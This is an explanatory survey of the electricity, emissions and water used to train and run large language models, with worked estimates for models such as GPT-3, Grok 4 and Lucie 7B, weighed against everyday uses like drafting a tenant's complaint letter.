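# The energy and environmental cost of large language models weighed against the needs they serve

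## The question, the terms and the units

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text should come next. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. The models run in data centres, on machines that need electricity, cooling water and regular replacement. People use them to produce letters, summaries, computer code and explanations. Digital sustainability is the study of how digital technology can meet people's needs without resource use or pollution that harms others now or later. Anyone who applies it to language models has to ask whether the needs the models serve justify what they consume.

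A tenant whose heating has been off for two weeks, and who has never written a formal complaint, might describe the problem to a chatbot in a hundred words, get a draft and ask for three rounds of changes. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates of the energy that AI tasks use, puts a short chat answer at 0.34 watt-hours. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. The draft and three revisions would take about 1.4 Wh, enough to light a 10-watt bulb for eight minutes. The estimates behind the 0.34 figure range from 0.16 to 0.99 Wh, so the letter could take about half as much energy or nearly three times as much. Even the highest estimate would light the bulb for less than half an hour. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini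 assistant uses 0.26 millilitres of cooling water, about five drops.

The benefit to the tenant is perhaps half an hour saved. The letter may be worth far more than that if it gets the heating back on and the tenant could not have written it alone, but it may do more harm than good if it gets the law wrong. No meter can measure these effects, and it is not obvious which requests meet a need at all. In *Sustainable AI Assistance Through Digital Sobriety*, Jennings, Deb and de Souza Santos (2026) sorted software questions by whether they really required a chatbot. They put requests made for convenience in a separate category because they thought the necessity of such requests was subjective. Still, almost any benefit would justify using 1.4 Wh.

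Suppose a billion people each write such a letter every day. The machines would draw about 57 megawatts around the clock, roughly what 47,000 American households use. That is a large load for a town but a negligible one for the world. However, this estimate assumes that everyone uses AI as the tenant does, and some requests take far more electricity. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled AI use at Australian universities and found that the heaviest tenth of requests took about 60% of the electricity. A university that multiplied a "typical" figure by the number of prompts its people typed would miss at least 70% of the modelled total.

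The model that writes the letters also took energy to produce, in a computation called a training run. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) compares a reported 7,200 megawatt-hours for training OpenAI's GPT-4 with 750 megawatt-hours a day for answering ChatGPT's queries, at 0.3 Wh each. At that rate, ten days of queries use more energy than the training did. Spread over a year of the same traffic, the training run adds less than 0.01 Wh to each answer. The comparison is rough, because the 0.3 Wh figure is for a later model, GPT-4o. It also understates the energy used for training, because it covers only one finished run. According to Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, companies use many times as much computation on experiments, abandoned approaches and models they never release.

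The energy used for the letter is easy to justify, but some uses take hundreds of times more, and the people who live beside a data centre's gas turbines don't necessarily benefit from what it produces.

### Tokens, training, inference and agents

The tenant's words reach the model as tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. A token is often part of a word, as in Garland and Heneghan's example of "un-", "break" and "able", but it can also be a whole word or a punctuation mark. The model processes the tokens of the request, then generates its reply one token at a time. It calculates each new token using its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine what it produces.

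Training sets those numbers. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) defines it as an intensive computation that updates the parameters repeatedly until the model is accurate. Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent leading model takes about 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. If everyone on Earth performed one operation every second, they would need some 400 million years to finish. A company trains a model before releasing it and often repeats the training for new versions.

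Inference is the computation a trained model does each time somebody uses it. One inference takes a tiny fraction of the computation of a training run, but the total grows with every use.

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, repeatedly calling itself and other tools. If the tenant had asked an agent to look up the housing rules, fill in the council's form and file it, the model would have had to reprocess a growing amount of text at each step. Bahi's reference value for one coding agent task is 150 Wh, as much as 440 short answers. That value comes from a single analyst's estimate, so it deserves much less trust than the 0.34 Wh figure for a short answer.

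All of this happens in data centres, which are buildings full of servers. Chips called graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic. They run hot, and operators pack them tightly into cabinets the size of fridges. In modern data centres, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates beside the chips and passes their heat to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors.

### Units of energy and power

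People often confuse two units used in writing about AI, the watt and the watt-hour. The watt measures power, which is the rate at which a device uses energy, and the watt-hour measures the total energy it uses over a period. A kettle draws much more power than a router, but the router may well use more energy over a year because it is always on and the kettle runs only briefly.

The table uses Ostrovsky's figure for an average American household, 29,000 Wh a day, and counts the tenant's letter at 1.4 Wh.

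| Unit | In watt-hours | About as much as | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watt-hour (Wh) | 1 | a 10-watt bulb uses in six minutes | less than one |
| Kilowatt-hour (kWh) | 1,000 | a household uses in 50 minutes | 700 |
| Megawatt-hour (MWh) | 1 million | a household uses in five weeks | 700,000 |
| Gigawatt-hour (GWh) | 1 billion | 94 households use in a year | 700 million |
| Terawatt-hour (TWh) | 1 trillion | 94,000 households use in a year | 700 billion |

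On this scale the reported energy for training GPT-4 is 7.2 GWh, or what about 680 households use in a year.

Developers describe a new data centre in megawatts or gigawatts because they must secure that much power from the grid. A constant load of one gigawatt uses about 8.8 TWh a year. Bahi converts personal use to power demand by dividing the watt-hours each person uses in a day by 24, which gives the average number of gigawatts that a billion such people draw. A billion people using 24 Wh a day each therefore draw one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. For the same billion people, the letters alone would take 6% of a reactor's output, and one agent task per person per day would take the output of more than six reactors.

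### Overhead and carbon intensity

Some of the electricity that enters a data centre never reaches a computer. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the building's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment, so a building with no overhead would have a PUE of 1. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports an American average of 1.59 in 2020 and a figure of 1.11 for a Google site in Iowa. For every 1,000 kWh of computing, the average building took in 1,590 kWh and the Iowa site 1,110 kWh.

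PUE counts the energy used by idle servers as computing energy, so a low PUE doesn't show how much of the energy goes to active servers. Google's data centers have a PUE of about 1.1, but Elsworth and colleagues found that active AI chips accounted for only 58% of the energy per prompt. Ordinary processors, memory and machines held in reserve used most of the rest.

Carbon intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity. It is usually measured in grams of CO2 equivalent (CO2e) per kilowatt-hour, which puts CO2, methane, nitrous oxide and the other greenhouse gases on a common scale. Patterson and colleagues give 429 grams for the average American mix and 478 for the grid around the Iowa site. The Iowa figure falls to 80 once they subtract the clean electricity that Google bought on the same grid in the same hour. The tenant's letter accounts for just under 0.6 grams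 of CO2e at the American average and 0.1 grams at the lower Iowa figure.

Patterson and colleagues combine these terms in one deliberately simple formula:

footprint = (energy for training + number of queries × energy per query) × carbon intensity

In this formula, training makes up less of the total the more people use the model, so a small saving per query can outweigh a large one in training. With GPT-4's reported figures, the two terms inside the brackets become equal after 24 billion queries. But the formula covers only the running of the machines. Patterson and colleagues leave out the manufacture and disposal of the hardware, and the formula also omits water use and what people gain from the model.

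### Two meanings of sustainable AI

In 1987, the World Commission on Environment and Development defined sustainable development as development that meets present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs." The economist Edward Barbier proposed a definition with environmental, social and economic pillars the same year, according to *Bridging the Gap* (2025). People who write about AI mostly use "sustainability" to mean only the environmental pillar.

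Even in that narrow use, the word covers two different things, which the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe (2021) distinguished in *Sustainable AI*. The sustainability of AI concerns the energy and materials used, and the emissions produced, in building and running AI systems. AI for sustainability is the use of AI for environmental or development ends, such as extending access to clean electricity. Van Wynsberghe objected that money and attention went to the second while the first stayed under-researched, and argued that a project using AI for the climate must also account for its own emissions.

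That seems right, but the tenant's letter doesn't fit either branch well. The first applies because the letter has a footprint, but its purpose is to get a flat heated, not to help the climate. Most of what people ask of a chatbot is like this. Counting only environmental gains therefore leaves out nearly everything people use the models for, while counting every conceivable gain can excuse any amount of electricity use. Van Wynsberghe's broader definition of sustainable AI covers the letter because it includes social justice as well as ecological integrity, but it gives no rule for how much weight the letter should get.

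### Three levels of impact

In 2022 Lynn Kaack of the Hertie School in Berlin and colleagues sorted the effects of machine learning on greenhouse gas emissions into three levels. The computing level covers the electricity the machines use and the emissions from making them, which are part of the hardware's embodied impact. The application level covers the direct effects of using the system, such as lower emissions from better control of a building's heating or higher emissions from faster oil exploration. The system-wide level covers changes in how people live and what they buy. For example, self-driving cars may use less fuel per kilometre but still raise total emissions if people travel more as a result.

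The tenant's case has effects at all three levels. At the computing level, it used 1.4 Wh. At the application level, the letter may have spared the tenant a drive to an advice office. It may also have got a gas boiler running again, and a 10 kW boiler uses twice as much energy in one second as the whole correspondence did. At the system-wide level, complaints that take five minutes to write may become far more common, and landlords may start using chatbots to answer them.

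Kaack and colleagues warned that the effects that are easiest to measure are probably not the largest, and the boiler example supports this. It also shows a limit of the scheme, because the three levels track only greenhouse gases and so the warm flat counts only as an increase in emissions.

### From training runs to data centres

The debate started with a paper on training, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (natural language processing), published in 2019. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum ran several language models for up to a day each, sampled the power the processors drew, and scaled up using the training times the models' developers had reported. For a translation model called the big Transformer, eight GPUs and their supporting hardware drew 1,515 watts for 84 hours. Multiplying by a PUE of 1.58 gives 201 kWh, or 192 pounds (87 kg) of CO2e at the American carbon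 intensity of the time. A round-trip flight between New York and San Francisco emits about ten times as much per passenger.

Few people remember the 192-pound figure. The same table listed 626,155 pounds of emissions for a neural architecture search, an automated hunt for a better model design that trains many variants, and 126,000 pounds for the lifetime of a car, including fuel. The comparison became the slogan "five cars". Van Wynsberghe's paper opens by attributing roughly 600,000 pounds to the training of a single model, and mentions the search only later. Strubell and colleagues had already weighed the search against its benefit, noting that it improved a standard translation score by just 0.1 for at least $150,000 of rented computing. They suggested that the energy might be better spent on heating a family's home.

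Two years later Patterson and colleagues, a team mostly from Google with access to the real search process, hardware and data centre, cut the estimate for the search by a factor of 88, to about 3.2 tonnes. They also argued that the search had saved more emissions than it caused, because the design it found saved 48 tonnes when Google developed a single later chatbot. But they raised Strubell and colleagues' estimate for an ordinary training run in an average data centre by about half, to 316 kWh, because they measured the power of the whole system, including its network connections and fans.

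After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, attention moved from training to everyday use, although Patterson and colleagues had already cited industry estimates that inference made up 80 to 90% of the machine-learning workload. Early estimates of the energy used per task were high. As late as 2024, Science News' *Generative AI is an energy hog* carried an estimate that writing one email with a chatbot took seven times the energy of a full phone charge, or roughly 100 Wh. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put an average query at 0.34 Wh, without explaining what the figure included, and that August Google published a measured figure of 0.24 Wh for a median prompt. Data centres became a public issue during 2025 and 2026. Homeowners in the United States blamed them for rising electricity bills, residents of Memphis breathed exhaust from gas turbines that xAI had installed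 to power one, and protesters opposed new sites in countries including Chile, India and Japan.

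## How training a model uses electricity

The gas turbines in Memphis powered Colossus, the data centre where xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025. Training is an unusual load for a power supply because thousands of chips work on one calculation for weeks or months. Each chip runs the model on its own share of the text, compares the model's predicted tokens with the actual next tokens, and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then exchange results, update the parameters and begin the next batch. They draw power even while they wait for one another.

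To find the electricity a run used, Patterson and colleagues multiply four numbers:

energy in kWh = number of chips × hours × average power per chip in kW × PUE

Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run, are the usual measure of a training run's size. Multiplying chip-hours by the power per chip gives the energy used by the computing equipment. The power per chip should include the chip's share of the memory, fans, network equipment and ordinary processors around it. Some estimates include only the chip, so their totals are too low. Multiplying by power usage effectiveness (PUE) then adds the energy used for cooling and lost in power conversion.

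### GPT-3 as a worked example

GPT-3, from 2020, is old and small by current standards, but OpenAI measured its power draw and shared the result with Patterson and colleagues. OpenAI trained the model on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips for 14.8 days, or 3.55 million chip-hours. Each chip and its share of the server drew 330 watts on average, and the data centre had a PUE of 1.10. Multiplying the chip-hours, wattage and PUE gives about 1,290 MWh. Patterson and colleagues give 1,287 MWh, and the difference comes from rounding the days.

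Patterson and colleagues put the emissions from training GPT-3 at 552 tonnes of CO2e, as much as three round trips of a whole passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. Dividing 552 tonnes by 1,287 MWh gives 429 grams per kWh, the American average for 2020. They used that average instead of a figure for the Microsoft data centre where the run took place, so the emissions figure is a rougher estimate than the electricity figure, which is close to a measurement. Emissions depend heavily on the grid. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026) lists BLOOM, an open model of almost the same size trained in France, at 433 MWh and 24.7 tonnes. BLOOM used about a third of GPT-3's electricity and emitted less than a twentieth as much CO2e.

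### When the chip-hours are secret

Most companies don't publish chip-hours. An outsider can still estimate them from the number of arithmetic operations in the run:

chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600)

The number of operations is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which makes 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, almost the same as OpenAI's own count. A V100's peak speed is 125 trillion operations a second, according to its manufacturer. In practice the chips performed 24.6 trillion a second, or 20% of the peak, because they spent much of their time moving data and waiting. With that percentage, the formula again gives 3.55 million chip-hours.

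An outsider has to guess the percentage. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) compared models for which developers had published both the chip-hours and the operations, and found a typical value of 27%. Using that value for GPT-3 would give about 940 MWh, which is 27% below the real figure. An error of this size is tolerable when the alternative is no estimate. That is often the case, since only 15% of the 897 models in the Epoch AI database the paper used came with both a training time and a number of chips.

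### Estimates for frontier models

Morand and colleagues calculate that training GPT-4, released in 2023, used 32.8 GWh, more than four times the 7.2 GWh given in *The environmental impact of ICT*. They start from an estimated 57 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips and assume that every chip drew its full rated power, which probably makes their total somewhat high. The lower figure is harder to defend, because over the same 57 million hours it averages 126 watts per chip, including cooling, while an A100 is rated at about 400 watts. If 32.8 GWh is right, ChatGPT's queries would take 44 days, rather than ten, to use as much electricity as the training did.

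The most detailed public estimate for a newer model is Epoch AI's for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, based on xAI's statements about an earlier model and how far the company scaled up. An H100 draws at most 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.03 to include other hardware, by about three-quarters because chips rarely run at their maximum, and by a PUE of 1.2 to include cooling and other data center overhead. This gives nearly 1.3 kWh per chip-hour and 310 GWh for the whole run, as much as 29,000 American households use in a year. The estimate's main weakness is the number of chip-hours, because xAI's statements are vague.

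Other methods give lower estimates. AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate* reports a Stanford estimate of 72,816 tonnes of CO2e for Grok 4, less than half of Epoch AI's 154,000. Epoch AI assumed that gas supplied all the power, at 490 grams per kWh. The Stanford figure would correspond to about 150 GWh at that carbon intensity, or about 190 GWh at the American average. The operations formula can be applied to Ostrovsky's estimate of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for a frontier run. An H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At 27% of that speed, the run would take about 100 million chip-hours and, with Epoch AI's power assumptions, use about 130 GWh.

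One finished frontier run in 2025 therefore plausibly used 130 to 310 GWh, or 100 to 240 times as much as GPT-3. The leading models of late 2026 have probably taken more. According to Ostrovsky, the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year. If it doubled again after Grok 4, a hypothetical run of the same length a year later would have used about 600 GWh. Bahi and colleagues point out that the developers of several recent frontier models have published neither the energy used nor the full amount of computation.

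### Lucie 7B, a run with a public account

Lucie 7B is a French open model with 7 billion parameters. Training it took about three months and 574,564 H100-hours on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. That is roughly 1/430 of the estimate for Grok 4. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) calculates the model's footprint under a French standard for frugal AI.

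They could read the electricity meters, so they didn't have to guess the power per chip. The part of Jean Zay that holds its 1,456 H100s uses 10,299 MWh a year, including storage, power conversion and cooling. Researchers use about 11.4 million chip-hours a year on it. That works out to 0.9 kWh per chip-hour, which puts Lucie's share at about 520 MWh. The chips are idle for about a tenth of the year, and dividing by the hours in use spreads the electricity they use while idle over the jobs that ran.

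Léobet and colleagues put the emissions at 21.1 tonnes of CO2e. Electricity and making the hardware contribute nearly equal shares, because French electricity emits only about 22 grams per kWh. On the grid that Patterson and colleagues assumed for GPT-3, the electricity alone would have emitted more than 220 tonnes. Splitting the text into 2.3 trillion tokens on ordinary processors added 15 kilograms.

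At the average of 0.9 kWh per chip-hour metered at Jean Zay, training Grok 4 would have taken about 220 GWh instead of 310. The true value may well lie between the two, because the Jean Zay average includes many small jobs that don't push the chips as hard as a large training run does.

### What development adds to the final run

In 2021, Patterson and colleagues hoped someone would find a rule of thumb for how much electricity goes into the experiments and failed runs before a final training run. Morrison, Na and colleagues published the first measurements in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. The final runs, for models of 20 million to 13 billion parameters, used 913 MWh, and 813 development runs used another 459 MWh. Both figures are lower bounds because the team measured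 only the graphics chips.

Their power logs, with several readings a second, also show that an H100 drew over 600 watts in the middle of training. The draw fell to just over 100 watts, about 15% of the maximum, every time the system stopped to save a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters from which it can restart after a fault. So a chip still uses a fair amount of electricity when it does no useful work. The drops are also hard for the grid to handle, because one long run can produce thousands of them, and at the scale of Colossus demand may fall by many megawatts and recover within moments.

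Developing Olmo 3, the institute's next generation of models, used far more electricity than the final training runs. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) estimates that the whole project used 12.3 GWh, this time including the rest of the servers. The final runs took 1.9 GWh, about 15% of the total. The paper's emissions figures imply that generating artificial training text took another 2 GWh and that experiments and failed runs took 8.3 GWh.

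The 2026 paper puts development's share of the computation at 82%, up from about 50% in the earlier project. The actual increase was larger, because in the 2025 data development used half as much electricity as the final runs, or a third of the total.

The main reason for the increase is that training now has more stages. After the model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and to reason, and each stage has its own settings to test. Development took 68.5% of the computation for the first stage of Olmo 3 and over 90% for every later one. The reasoning version also needed extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens, and writing them took 87% of the electricity used to turn the larger model into a reasoning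 model. The chips that update the parameters sat idle about three-quarters of the time. In total, this work used 98 MWh, which is 17 times as much as the equivalent work on the ordinary version but far less than the 1,515 MWh used for the base model that both versions share.

A research institute might experiment more than a company does, but company spending shows a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, studied OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Morrison and colleagues report that Denain and Wu put final runs at just 10 to 23% of these companies' spending on computing for research and development. If xAI's proportions were similar, Grok 4's 310 GWh would be part of a research total of 1,350 to 3,100 GWh. This is a loose extrapolation, because spending doesn't directly measure electricity use and a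 research budget also pays for models that are released later or never released.

### The forecast that training's footprint would shrink

In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), Patterson and most of the same team predicted that carbon emissions from training would start to fall within the decade if everyone used efficient model designs, chips made for machine learning, large cloud data centres, and sites with clean electricity.

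Between 2017 and 2021, the energy needed to train a language model to the same quality fell by a factor of 83, and the emissions fell by a factor of 747. Eighteen months after GPT-3, Google's GLaM outperformed it using about a third of the training energy. Machine learning stayed at 10 to 15% of Google's energy use in the weeks sampled in 2019, 2020 and 2021. But Google's total energy use rose from 12.2 TWh in 2019 to 15.4 TWh in 2020, so a constant share meant that machine learning used about a quarter more energy in a year.

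Morand and colleagues examined 234 models from 2013 to 2025 and found that training energy and emissions had grown exponentially. Emissions still rose when they assumed that the electricity used for training had become 25% cleaner each year since 2019. Models trained on more efficient chips tended to take more energy to train.

Both papers can be right, because they measured different things. Patterson's team measured the energy needed to reach a given quality, which did fall. Morand's team looked at the models developers chose to train, and developers used the efficiency gains to train bigger ones. The growth rates make rising energy use per run almost inevitable. AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, but the computation in frontier runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's study of their power demands.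 Dividing the growth in computation by the growth in efficiency gives a rough tripling of energy per run each year. The increase from GPT-3 to Grok 4, about 240-fold in five years, matches that rate.

Developers met only some of the forecast's conditions. They bought efficient chips and built large data centres, but Colossus ran on gas power that emitted more carbon per kilowatt-hour than the average American grid. Meeting the conditions more fully would have slowed the growth in emissions but not stopped it, because switching to cleaner electricity can cut emissions only once, while the amount of computation keeps multiplying.

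Morand and colleagues suspect a rebound effect, in which greater efficiency causes extra use that cancels the saving. Their data fit this explanation but don't establish it, because competition and abundant investment could have made the models grow anyway. They estimate the energy use of individual training runs, not the industry's total, but the total is unlikely to have shrunk, since there are more models each year and the largest runs use more energy. Epoch AI expects the largest single runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

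### Sharing training out over use

A training run serves everyone who later uses the model, so a fair figure for one use should include a small part of it. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a formula for this. Without its term for the manufacture of hardware, it reads:

energy per use = energy to answer + (experiments + training) ÷ number of uses in the model's lifetime

If training takes 100 GWh and people send the model a trillion prompts, training adds 0.1 Wh per prompt, almost a third of the 0.34 Wh that a short answer uses. The table shows the same calculation for other cases. Its last column assumes that Grok 4's final training run used 23% of the computing that went into developing the model, the top of the range from the company accounts.

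| Uses in the model's lifetime | Training of 100 GWh | Grok 4's final run, 310 GWh | Grok 4 with development, 1,350 GWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10 Wh | 31 Wh | 135 Wh |
| 100 billion | 1 Wh | 3.1 Wh | 13.5 Wh |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 Wh | 0.31 Wh | 1.35 Wh |
| 10 trillion | 0.01 Wh | 0.03 Wh | 0.14 Wh |

The number of uses depends on how popular the model is and how soon its developer replaces it. ChatGPT's reported daily electricity use corresponds to 2.5 billion queries at 0.3 Wh each. A model that handled all of them would take 400 days to reach a trillion queries. Each query's share of a 100 GWh training run would be 0.22 Wh if the company retired the model after six months, and 0.05 Wh if it retired the model after two years. Nobody knows the total while a model is still in service, so any per-query figure published at its release depends on a guess about how much it will be used.

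For open models like Lucie, the count may never be known, because anyone can download them and run them privately. Developers also reuse their work. Both versions of Olmo 3 were built from one base model, and there is no single correct way to divide the electricity used to train that base between them.

The result is an average. The tenant who sends one more prompt doesn't cause any more training, since that electricity has already been used. But steady demand from millions of tenants gives the company a reason, and the money, to train the next model. The average is a reasonable way to share out responsibility for training, though it doesn't show what would happen if one person stopped.

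### When inference overtakes training

Fernandez and colleagues find that people would have to use OLMo 2 7B, a small model, billions of times before inference used more electricity than training. The total electricity per use depends heavily on how many times the model is used over its lifetime, until that number reaches at least tens of billions.

The break-even point, the number of requests at which running a model has used as much electricity as training it, depends on how a company runs the model. In tests by Morrison and colleagues, an H100 chip that received one request a second used about 0.15 Wh for each, and the model broke even after 1 billion requests. When all the requests arrived at once, the chip could process many of them together, using less than 0.01 Wh for each, and the break-even point rose to 21 billion. Efficient service therefore makes training a larger share of the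 footprint, even as the total falls. More training also raises that share. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, on far more text to get a better small model, and its break-even point was between 9 and 276 billion requests.

Commercial models have larger totals for both training and use. The French developer Mistral reported that training its Large 2 model and running it for 18 months emitted 20,400 tonnes of CO2e, and that a 400-token reply emits 1.14 grams, according to a summary by the software developer Simon Willison. The total doesn't separate training from use, but even if training caused all of it, 18 billion replies would emit as much. The 310 GWh used to train Grok 4 would power about 900 billion short answers, roughly a year of ChatGPT's traffic at 2.5 billion queries a day, but only 2 billion agent tasks at 150 Wh each.

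Company-wide figures include all the experiments and don't require guessing a model's lifetime. Inference made up about 70% of the power Meta used for AI and 60% at Google, according to figures that Fernandez and colleagues collected. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that research and inference each took roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, and that research took the larger share the year before. If electricity followed the same split, OpenAI used about one watt-hour for research and training in 2025 for every watt-hour it used to answer people. Some of the electricity for research and training went into models that will answer later prompts, so the ratio overstates the electricity attributable to today's users for as long as the company keeps growing.

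## How using a model consumes electricity, from one prompt to total demand

The chips process the tokens of a request all together, in a stage called prefill. Writing the reply, a stage called decode, needs another pass through the model for every token. Decode usually takes most of the time and electricity, so the length of the reply tends to matter more than the length of the question. Garland and Heneghan calculate the energy of a request from the time the two stages take:

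energy in Wh = power in watts × (tokens read × seconds per token read + tokens written × seconds per token written) ÷ 3,600

They multiply the result by PUE, then by 1.31 to allow for network equipment, spare machines and hours of low demand.

### Why sharing a chip saves electricity

Suppose the tenant's letter comes from a model with 70 billion parameters, running on one Nvidia H200 chip. At one byte each, the parameters fill about half of the chip's 141 gigabytes of memory. To write each token, the chip reads every parameter from memory, which takes about 15 milliseconds at 4.8 terabytes a second. The arithmetic for that token, roughly two operations per parameter, takes 0.14 milliseconds at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A chip that serves only the tenant therefore spends nearly all its time reading parameters from memory.

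Operators group requests into batches, so that one pass through the model's weights in memory produces the next token of a hundred replies or more. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, University of Michigan, 2026) measured 46 text, image and video models in 1,858 configurations and found that larger batches can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. Larger batches also make each reply arrive more slowly, so a company that promises quick answers uses more electricity per token.

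Memory limits the size of a batch. For each conversation, the chip stores intermediate results, called the KV cache, so it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. The cache grows with the conversation, so fewer long conversations fit in a batch. A long reply has more tokens, and each token also takes more energy.

Larger models have more parameters to fetch and so need more energy per token. Many recent models reduce this energy with a design called mixture of experts, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. In the Michigan tests, a 30-billion-parameter model that used 3 billion at a time needed 3.56 times less energy per token than an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. But the unused parameters still take up memory. A 235-billion-parameter model that used 22 billion at a time needed more energy than the 32-billion one because it had to run on more chips.

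### Measurements of Llama 3.1

The best-known figures from the Michigan group are for Meta's Llama 3.1 models. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which imitates a busy commercial service. The researchers send a large set of requests to a server, wait until its batches are full, and divide the energy the graphics chips use by the number of tokens generated. Multiplying the result by the average number of tokens in a reply gives the energy per reply. Estimates that instead assume every chip draws its full rated power were as much as 4.1 times too high.

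Reporters at MIT Technology Review relied on the Llama figures because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wouldn't share useful ones, as Willison noted. According to Futurism's *High Voltage*, a reply took 57 joules with the smallest, 8-billion-parameter version and 3,353 joules with the largest, 405-billion-parameter version. The reporters doubled both figures to allow for cooling and other equipment, which gave 114 joules (0.03 Wh) and 6,706 joules (1.9 Wh). The largest version has 51 times as many parameters as the smallest and used 59 times as much energy.

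Doubling is a rough correction. Google found that its own service used 1.72 times as much energy in total as the active AI chips did, a ratio that would put the largest Llama at 1.6 Wh. The way a laboratory runs the test makes a much bigger difference. Elsworth and colleagues note that two methods of measuring the 70-billion-parameter Llama gave about 1.7 Wh and 0.28 Wh per prompt. One well-known benchmark, the AI Energy Score, sends a single request at a time, which can take substantially more energy per token than running a full server, according to *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). The Michigan tests keep the server full, which is close to the best case. A real service has quiet hours, so its energy use per token probably falls between the results of these two kinds of test.

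### What Google's 0.24 Wh includes

Google recorded the power drawn by the machines that ran its Gemini service in May 2025 and divided the energy they used by the number of prompts. The median text prompt used 0.24 Wh: 0.14 for the AI chips, 0.06 for ordinary processors and memory, and 0.02 each for idle machines and the building's overhead. Google would have reported 0.10 Wh if it had counted only the chips in the most efficient tenth of its data centres. The 0.24 Wh figure excludes the energy used by the user's phone, the internet connection and training.

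Google's published median energy per prompt can be well below the average. Google works out the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranks the models from lowest to highest, and publishes the average for the model that handles the middle prompt. If a small model answered 60% of prompts at 0.2 Wh each and a large one answered 40% at 2 Wh, the median would be 0.2 Wh and the average across all prompts would be 0.92 Wh. If the large model's energy use then doubled, the average would rise to 1.72 Wh, but the median wouldn't change.

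Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very long prompts, and a few little-used models, would distort an average. The median is a good choice for telling the tenant how much electricity a letter takes, but it is unsuitable for calculating Google's total, which depends on the average.

The same method affects the 33-fold fall in energy per median prompt that Google claims between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. The improvements they list include mixture of experts, smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, and speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check. These savings are real, but the median depends on which model serves the middle prompt, so moving most users to a smaller model lowers it at once. The comparison also doesn't hold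 the questions or the quality of the answers fixed. The starting point was high too, since a 33-fold fall to 0.24 Wh implies about 8 Wh in 2024, well above the 3 Wh that an outside researcher, Alex de Vries, had estimated for a ChatGPT prompt the year before. It would be unwise to expect another 33-fold fall in the following year.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers, and every token takes energy. In the Michigan tests on Nvidia's newer B200 chips, replies in ordinary conversation averaged 717 tokens and took 184 joules (0.05 watt-hours) each. Replies to problem-solving tasks with reasoning switched on averaged 6,988 tokens and took 4,625 joules (1.3 watt-hours), 25 times as much energy. These figures cover only the graphics chips.

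Qwen 3 32B can run with or without reasoning, so comparing the two modes shows where the increase comes from. Its replies were 11 times as long with reasoning as without. Each token took 1.5 times as much energy at the same batch size, because the chip had more stored text to handle. The longer replies also filled the memory, which cut the largest possible batch from 512 to 128 and raised the energy per token by another factor of 1.4. Multiplying the three factors gives the measured 23-fold increase in energy per reply.

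The figure of 25 reflects differences between the two sets of questions as well as the effect of extended thinking. Chat questions call for less working than mathematics problems. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) compares agents doing multi-step work on the same problems with and without extended thinking. Extended thinking increased the number of tokens by 21 to 75%, and the energy per token differed by less than 1%.

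### Agents

Each call an agent makes to its model usually includes what happened in the earlier ones. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens of instructions, file contents and results. The finished record is 80,000 tokens long, but the model's input totals 1.64 million tokens because every call includes the earlier material again. *Where Does the Energy Go?* reports measurements that fit the expected pattern. Energy per turn generally rose as a session went on because the turns took longer, while power stayed fairly steady.

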